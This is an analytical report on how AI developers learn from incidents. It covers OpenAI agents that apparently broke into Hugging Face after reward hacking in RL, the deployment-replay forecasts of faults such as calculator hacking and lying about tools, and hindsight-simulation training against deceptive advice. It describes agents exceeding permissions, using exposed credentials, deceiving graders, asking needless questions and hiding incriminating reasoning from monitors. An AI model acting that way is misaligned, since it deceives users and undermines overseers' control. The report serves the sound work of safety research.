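OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. The full combination may well be rare, but its parts were not rare, since agents had been leaving notes for one another since 12 May in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had shown a general tendency to improvise message boards since at least that month. In late May, agents in an unrelated run used other people's exposed credentials to create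 material on Hugging Face.

An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

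These early signs were more useful than the attack itself for studying training because they were more frequent, less harmful, and appeared while Internal Model 1 was still in training. By counting them, a developer could have tracked the tendency from week to week, much as Waymo uses injuries as earlier evidence about deaths.

### OpenAI's account of the cause

To find out how the models had learned this behaviour, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the reasoning and actions recorded during earlier RL runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a gap in the task's set-up, copied the original and received a positive reward, so training made the behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but its tools couldn't do this. It took control of parts of the system it wasn't meant to touch,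 changed the time and was again rewarded.

This kind of probing became more common during at least one training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. Unauthorised communication stayed at roughly the same rate overall, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of legitimate training in which models share work through an approved tool.

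On this account, the attack was a reward hack that had spread beyond the tasks in which the model learned it. The evidence fits this account and is more direct than anything OpenAI published about the GPT-4o update, because it includes individual training examples that earned the wrong reward. But the behaviour's rise during training doesn't prove that those rewards caused the attack. Models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model will succeed more often when it probes its surroundings. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". As with the goblins, it reports no comparison with a model trained without the suspect rewards.

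Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this part of the account. OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, although METR had included both questions in its own proposal for such investigations. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the proposal covers whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific RL runs and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. Willison (2026) independently suspected on 8 August that RL was the key to what went wrong, but he was reasoning from OpenAI's early timeline and had no access to the training data.

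There is a deeper disagreement about what counts as a fix. Shortly before OpenAI disclosed the attack, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, criticised its handling of another long-running internal model. OpenAI had taken that model offline because it kept exceeding its limits to finish its tasks. The company built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions better, added monitoring and then restored access. It reported no "serious" circumvention since.

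Mowshowitz objected that these measures mostly catch the model's attempts and leave its motive for making them in place. If he is right, each fix may lead the model to a different exploit. He also took the word "serious" to imply that lesser violations had continued. OpenAI's reassurance was also limited to the activity it monitored. By the time he wrote, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during tests that the company's reasoning monitors did not cover.

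### The pauses and what they allowed

OpenAI made several decisions about training and release over the next ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to Hugging Face and discloses its involvement. It quarantines Internal Model 1. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused RL on models intended for deployment for two weeks. Its largest planned RL run stays on hold. |
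| 28 August | The largest run goes ahead. |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access without permission. OpenAI begins a second pause. |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models. |

Pausing training gives a developer more time to act on a problem it discovers late. OpenAI identified the goblin reward only after GPT-5.5's training had begun, but in August it held back its largest run while it investigated. During the delay, it ran smaller training experiments to see how models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. OpenAI says the pause significantly set back its research, and few developers would accept such a setback to fix a verbal tic.

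OpenAI is also making wider use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. A model can now earn reward for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training tasks teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their original permissions over long jobs. OpenAI has set severity thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.

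A reward for stopping directly addresses the condition most closely linked to the attack, but it could create a new exploit. Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions because a question carried no risk of a bad score. Suppose a solution earns 1, a failed attempt earns 0, and stopping earns 0.3 whenever the grader can't tell whether the task is possible. A model then maximises its expected reward by giving up on any such task that it has less than a 30 per cent chance of solving. To prevent this, OpenAI has to know which tasks are impossible. No model has yet solved 198 of the tasks, but some of those may still be solvable.

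A monitor used as part of the reward stops being an independent check on the model, as users' complaints do once a model is trained on them. OpenAI would therefore need to keep at least one monitor out of training.

### The September pause

News reports and OpenAI's later account suggest different reasons for why it paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. But according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means it began on 20 September, five days before the disclosure. OpenAI now attributes the pause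 to the research model that gained internet access in September. The order of public announcements therefore doesn't reliably show which outcome changed the company's training.

The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI allowed its largest run to go ahead. It shows that at least one model still exceeded its limits. It doesn't show that the August changes had failed, since the model may have learned this behaviour before OpenAI changed its rewards. One more incident is also weak evidence of whether such incidents had become more or less frequent. Detection had clearly improved. OpenAI stopped training on the day of the incident, whereas in July its security alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

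Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems and fixed the faults they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses during a pilot review. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

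These checks test whether OpenAI can contain a model that misbehaves, but not whether training has made misbehaviour less likely. To measure that, OpenAI could give old and new models the same impossible tasks in a secure setting, without the ChatGPT instructions that suppress the behaviour, and count how many stop, how many report the problem and how many act outside their permitted limits. METR's findings provide a rough starting point. In about 1,300 transcripts, it found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a person, and none where an agent did.

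### A release that internal tests stopped

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for a public outcome. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The July attack may have contributed indirectly to this decision by showing how much damage such behaviour could do.

Stopping a release because of test results spares the public any harm the model would have caused, and engineers can repeat a test hundreds of times to measure a rate. But nobody will learn whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved well in use, just as the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A model that passes the tests and then causes harm may produce an incident. A developer that learns only from incidents will therefore tend to make its tests stricter without finding out which of them were already too strict.

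If OpenAI trains a later version against the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it will also need new held-out tests to check the result.

### Harm that nobody noticed for months

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to emerge. It happened in June, was discovered in August, and was reported to the Australian government only in September.

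A count of known incidents made at the end of July would have missed the Medicare case, so its figure for June would have been too low. Counts for any recent month may also be too low. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. That number can't be compared directly with another company's, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look.

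The delay also limits what people can learn from an incident. Between June and August, OpenAI finished training one set of research models, paused its work on another and prepared its largest run. Behaviour that came to light in August could still influence that run, but notice in September came too late for an outside body to ask for changes before the run started.

### What the law requires developers to report

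Three sets of rules cover serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
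| The EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so none would have shortened the time between the access to the Medicare portal in June and its discovery in August. A 15-day limit could have shortened the wait between discovery and notice if it had applied to reports to the Australian government.

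The definitions also leave gaps. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and the agents' deception was aimed mostly at an automatic scorer, so it is debatable whether California's law covers the attack. The early signs in May and June, which would have been more useful for correcting the training, almost certainly did not qualify.

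An incident report in California must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. This is enough to alert the authorities but not to diagnose a trained behaviour. Reports under the EU's code are more detailed and include an analysis of the root cause, the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. The code also allows for a final report after the developer has resolved the incident. This is more realistic, because METR and OpenAI needed more than a month to publish their findings on the Hugging Face incident.

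Even the EU's list doesn't specifically include how training rewarded similar behaviour. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that outsiders need the exact prompts, the characteristics of the models and any relevant training to understand such incidents. Public incident databases rarely contain this material, since developers contribute to them voluntarily and tend to regard a model's reasoning as sensitive. To find out whether training had caused an attack, a regulator would need examples of similar behaviour from the training runs, the reward each example received and, ideally, the results of a small run with those rewards removed.

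## Replaying real conversations to predict failures before release

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Users were unlikely to notice this fault. OpenAI calls it calculator hacking and has attributed it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially as if it were a calculator".

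If training rewards a model for opening the browser, regardless of what it does there, typing in a sum is about the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT what a loan will cost. The arithmetic may well be right, which gives the user no reason to complain, but they could believe that ChatGPT had also looked up current interest rates. Yet OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this behaviour, called calculator hacking, in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour the company measured in its GPT-5 models.

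OpenAI has since developed a way to look for such faults before release. It takes real conversations with an old model and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI first described these "production evaluations" in December 2025 and published a fuller version, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure. (Williams also led the 2024 experiment in which a chatbot learned to exploit simulated users.)

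1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any important discoveries to the list, then freeze the graders, which are fixed instructions that a language model follows to recognise each fault.
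5. Use the share of replies that the graders flag as the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare.

For example, if the graders flag 24 of 200,000 replayed replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. If they later flag 84 of 700,000 real replies, the actual rate is also 12 per 100,000, which matches the forecast exactly.

Nobody receives the replayed replies, so a bad one does no harm. The conversations also include requests that no tester would have thought to write. Freezing the graders prevents a change in how they define a fault from being mistaken for a change in the model.

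Each replay covers only one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but some harm builds up slowly. If a new model tends to encourage a false belief over 30 messages, a replay won't reproduce that, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies.

The study covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details and excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, Codex, the API and any conversation with an attached file, so confidential and professional work is probably under-represented.

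For GPT-5.4, the graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine included inventing a tool's results, claiming to have finished work that wasn't done, and showing awareness of being tested.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test of disallowed content called Challenging Prompts, built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with the replay on nine kinds of content, focusing on cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay predicted the right direction for 12 of these 13 changes, and Challenging Prompts did so for 7.

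Extremist content accounts for much of the gap. None of the four models produced any on Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change from one model to the next, and the researchers counted all three ties as errors. With extremism excluded, the replay predicted 9 of 10 changes correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. The ties still show a weakness in the older test, because it missed a rise in extremist content in real replies from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

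Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the replay's accuracy as 92 per cent. That figure covers only disallowed content (12 out of 13). Across all tracked categories, including misaligned behaviour, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of large changes.

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three releases. However, almost any sensible forecast would correlate with the real rates, because some faults are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay, and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes every fault would be as common as it had been in GPT-5.2.

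The researchers compared the replay's forecasts with that assumption of no change, scoring each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. If a forecast gives a rate *q* and the graders then find *K* cases in *N* replies, the score is −[*K* ln *q* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *q*)]/*N*, and a lower score is better. The replay did better than the old rate on 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

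A few categories largely determine that average. The replay's estimate was nearly right for lying about tools, where the old rate was far too low. Its estimate for fabricated facts was badly wrong, while the old rate was fairly close. These two results almost cancel out, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking.

The replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI reasonably considers these the most important faults to predict. But limiting the comparison to them favours the replay, because the alternative, assuming no change, must be wrong for all of them. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change that much.

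### Changes to the registered forecasts

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis later. They then revised the forecasts once and corrected the analysis after seeing the results.

| Version | Better than the old rate | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March 2026 | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
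| Registered 20 April, with a more realistic replay | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the results were known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The April revision came after GPT-5.4's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They then found two mistakes that had made the replay look better by comparison. An error in the calculations had made Challenging Prompts seem less accurate than it was. They had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change seem worse.

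Williams and colleagues report these changes and say that the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory. The March forecasts are the closest to what OpenAI could have known when it decided to release the model, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative. Even these forecasts may have been made slightly after the release. The researchers say they came before it, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, is dated 5 March, and the period for measuring real rates, which was to begin seven days after release, started on 12 March. The timing matters little for the test, since nobody on the team had seen the real rates.

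### Why the replay missed calculator hacking

The replay's median error was 1.5-fold, but its largest, about 21-fold, was for calculator hacking, the fault that best illustrates why the method is needed. The replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 35.2.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' requests were the same as in real use, so any large difference had to come from the replay's software. The software explained most of the biggest errors, apparently including calculator hacking. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software. They suspect the main problem was a difference, since fixed, in how the replay and ChatGPT ran the model.

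OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the replay of GPT-5.6 Sol found no calculator hacking. This result calls for caution because the replay of GPT-5.4 wrongly suggested that the behaviour had almost disappeared. The newer result is more believable because OpenAI has improved the software, but a count from real traffic would be much better evidence.

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts from a pipeline OpenAI called "still experimental". By July, improvements had changed the pipeline so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. A developer could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old graders and software until it has made the comparison.

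Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the replay is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses when it replays coding sessions by its own employees.

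The researchers tested the simulation by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

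This kind of replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its employees used the model. OpenAI published that result on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face, in which some of the agents ran on Sol. The replay had detected a tendency to overstep limits, but replaying employees' ordinary coding sessions could hardly have predicted the attack itself.

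### Whether the model can recognise the test

A model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is. OpenAI notes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Replays may reduce this problem because the model sees a real conversation. Williams and colleagues checked this with three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested.

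| Measure | Real conversations | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

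Ordinary tests were easy to recognise by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some real conversations also looked like tests, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

The highest figure in the second row, 26.8 per cent, mostly reflects one test. It pools 15 tests of scheming, but about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 samples came from a single test in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. The rate was 43.7 per cent in that test and 4 per cent or lower in 13 of the other 14. Being able to recognise a test is evidently different from thinking about it while answering.

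The similar rates for replays and real conversations are encouraging, but they don't rule out that a model could tell the two apart. A future model might notice, for instance, that the earlier replies in a conversation don't sound like its own. OpenAI could test for this by showing a model pairs of real and replayed ChatGPT conversations, as it did with coding sessions.

### A public substitute for private conversations

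Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, the public collection that Potts and Sudhof searched for silent failures. Its contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with those in OpenAI's real traffic.

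Predictions from replaying WildChat conversations were less accurate than those from recent private data but still informative. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for replays of OpenAI's own conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would have less of a given fault 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

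Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, although the conversations were at least 18 months older than the model. This suggests that outsiders could find some new exploits without a developer's data, provided they can run the model with the same tools. But for six faults closely tied to agents' work, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting.

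Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the average error for those categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold without the reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger increase for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer shows little of the model's doubt.

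Researchers can use the same public conversations to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, for the 11 models that both covered. However, an OpenAI model did the judging and may have favoured other OpenAI models.

### Did one exploit replace another?

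Measuring many faults at once lets researchers look for exploit migration, which should lower one fault's rate and raise another's. The changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 seem to include an example.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
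| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

Confirmation hacking means asking for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task, much as Composer did. It fell by 61 per cent, while lying about tools more than tripled. These changes might suggest, but don't prove, that GPT-5.4 had learned to lie about tools instead of stalling.

Confirmation hacking fell by about 27 cases per 100,000 replies, while lying about tools rose by about 142. Even if every avoided case of confirmation hacking had become a lie about a tool, that would explain less than a fifth of the increase.

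Migration also requires a penalty on the original exploit, but Williams and colleagues don't report which faults OpenAI penalised while training GPT-5.4. The model may have become less inclined to ask questions for other reasons. GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's tests of medical conversations, including when important information might have been missing.

These changes are too large to be due to chance. In samples of about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, the calculator hacking rates work out to about 22 cases for GPT-5.2 and 246 for GPT-5.4. But OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings while the models were in use, and rates varied from week to week. In a typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than they changed between successive models. The opposite was true of the categories that changed most, so the rise in lying about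 tools may well be more than weekly variation.

When GPT-5.4 answered requests that people had originally sent to GPT-5.2, it lied about tools in 198.2 replies per 100,000, compared with 65.0 for GPT-5.2 in real use. Because the replay used the same requests, a change in what people asked for can't explain the difference. Calculator hacking was much rarer in the replay than in real use. If the same weights behaved so differently in the two settings, the behaviour probably depended partly on the software around the model, as the faults in Claude Code did.

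Grading errors could also produce such a pattern. If the grader wrongly flagged an extra 0.14 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies, that would account for the entire rise in lying about tools. When fabricated facts seemed to increase with GPT-5.5, OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false alarms, and that these might have affected the two models differently.

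A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether training penalised needless confirmation. OpenAI would replay the same conversations with both, using the same software, and count the replies with at least one serious fault. Adding up the rates for each fault would count some replies twice, since a fake search could be both calculator hacking and lying about tools. If the penalised model asked fewer needless questions but gave just as many faulty replies, with invented results making up the difference, that would be good evidence that the penalty had replaced one fault with another. OpenAI already does part of this, since its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol compare replays of the new and old models.

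### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can reveal only failures that occur in the sample. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it reliably. They assumed the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5 per cent total risk of missing at least one, or 0.5 per cent for each.

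The number of times a rare fault appears in a large sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is 20, the chance of seeing fewer than ten is about 0.5 per cent. In a sample of 700,000 replies, 20 cases correspond to a rate of one in 35,000. If one case is enough to recognise a failure, the rule of three applies, and only about three expected cases are needed.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. That is reassuring only if the audit can spot ten examples of an unfamiliar fault among 700,000 replies. Its one known success was detecting calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a much more common fault that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test. If the audit recognised only half the cases of a fault, that fault would have to be twice as common to be found as reliably.

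Known faults are easier to measure because a grader can look for them directly. Even so, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 messages would contain only three or four examples.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − e^−0.1) of appearing in a replay of 1 million. If people had 100 million conversations a week with the released model, the failure would happen about ten times a week.

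Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure occurs only when users ask the model to delete files, and such requests make up 0.1 per cent of conversations. The failure rate within that group is then one in 10,000, so a million replays from it would contain about 100 cases. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.1 per cent gives the overall rate. But the developer has to guess correctly which conversations are likely to trigger the failure, and old conversations may contain no examples if the failure depends on an ability that only the new model has.

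### The same graders on both sides

A forecast can match the rate measured after release even when the graders are poor, because the same graders produce both numbers. If they miss four-fifths of the lies about tools in each sample, a true rate of 500 per 100,000 will appear as 100 both before and after release. People would have to examine a random sample of replies, including those the graders had passed, to check for this.

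The problem could grow if models' reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in a replay of internal coding tasks. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra probably misbehaves less, since it also did better in several tests that measured its actions, but part of the 53 per cent drop in flags may reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

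The study also measures graded behaviour, not what happened to users. An invented search result might waste a minute or lead someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, and the grader counts one case either way. Replays can't show the difference because nobody receives or acts on the reply. To measure it, OpenAI could take a random sample of replies from real conversations that were flagged for lying about tools, check the facts and, with permission, ask users what they did with the answer. If 5 per cent had made a serious mistake as a result, GPT-5.4's rate of 206.8 flagged replies per 100,000 would mean about ten such mistakes per 100,000 replies. OpenAI would have to repeat the survey for later models, since the lies might become rarer but more convincing.

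## Training on predicted consequences

OpenAI's replays forecast how often a new model will misbehave, but nobody acts on the replayed replies. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user act on a model's advice, and collected the rating used for training only after the user had learned the outcome.

Training on predicted consequences is meant to correct a weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases its reward on people's ratings. People usually rate advice before acting on it, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, so their ratings depend partly on how they expect things to go. The model's words influence that expectation, so a shopping assistant can earn a high rating by making a television sound better than it is.

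### How hindsight simulation works

The method, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" predicts what follows, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement.
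4. The customer learns the result and says which of two assistants gave the better service.
5. Training makes the preferred assistant's behaviour more likely.

The world model doesn't need to see the conversation. If it doesn't, a false claim about a television can change what the customer buys but not how the simulated purchase turns out. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no reason to mislead the customer, as long as the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

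The simulation also has to run far enough into the future. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the steps after step *N* account for at most γ^(*N*+1) of the total value. With γ = 0.9, stopping after step 20 leaves out at most 11 per cent of the value. With γ = 0.99, which would suit software that has to work for years, it could leave out 81 per cent.

### Tasks and training results

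Liang and colleagues built three tasks: shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. Each product, restaurant or course had a price and eight features, and the listing could leave a feature unspecified. The assistant could see the full listing, but the customer had to ask about it.

The researchers measured "true utility" from the listing. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the requirement is 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

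For each task they collected 10,000 training comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and the world model, and the assistants were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used two main training algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) first trains a reward model to predict the customer's preferences, then uses RL to raise the assistant's score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected conversations. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

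| Training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Hindsight training lowered the ratings and made the average purchase worthwhile. When Llama-2-7B also served as its own world model, its predictions were less accurate, but utility under PPO was still positive, at 0.12.

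These results used "partial hindsight", in which customers learn only about the product they bought. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 machine did. The customer bought it and had no way to discover the cheaper one. In the same situation, an assistant trained on immediate feedback had lied about a feature. Hindsight training may therefore have replaced lying with withholding information, although one example can't establish that. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals all the outcome information and should expose such omissions.

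### The human study

The researchers then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned half to an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with hindsight. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants read prepared replies, chose whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

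| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on the first rating would have found almost no difference between the two assistants, since the difference appeared only when buyers learned what they had bought.

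The participants and their ratings were real, but the purchases were hypothetical, so nobody spent their own money or had to live with a disappointing television. During training, Liang and colleagues simulated everything, including the customers. They checked the simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and its preference matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26 per cent.

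### The surrogate index

Hindsight simulation asks a language model to predict a later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed estimating it from past records instead. Their method uses three kinds of data:

- *Y* is the long-term outcome, such as whether a code change causes a defect within six months.
- *S* is the set of early signals, or surrogates, such as whether programmers have to edit the change in its first week.
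- *X* is the set of characteristics fixed beforehand, such as whether the request was for a bug fix or a new feature.

The surrogate index, E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], is the average long-term outcome *Y* among past cases with the same early signals *S* and characteristics *X*. A developer estimates it from old data, runs a short experiment on a new model, and compares the average index of the experiment's two groups.

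Suppose past changes by an old coding model led to defects at these rates (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Defects within six months | Bug fix | New feature |
|---|---|---|
| Not edited in the first week | 2% | 6% |
| Edited in the first week | 10% | 20% |

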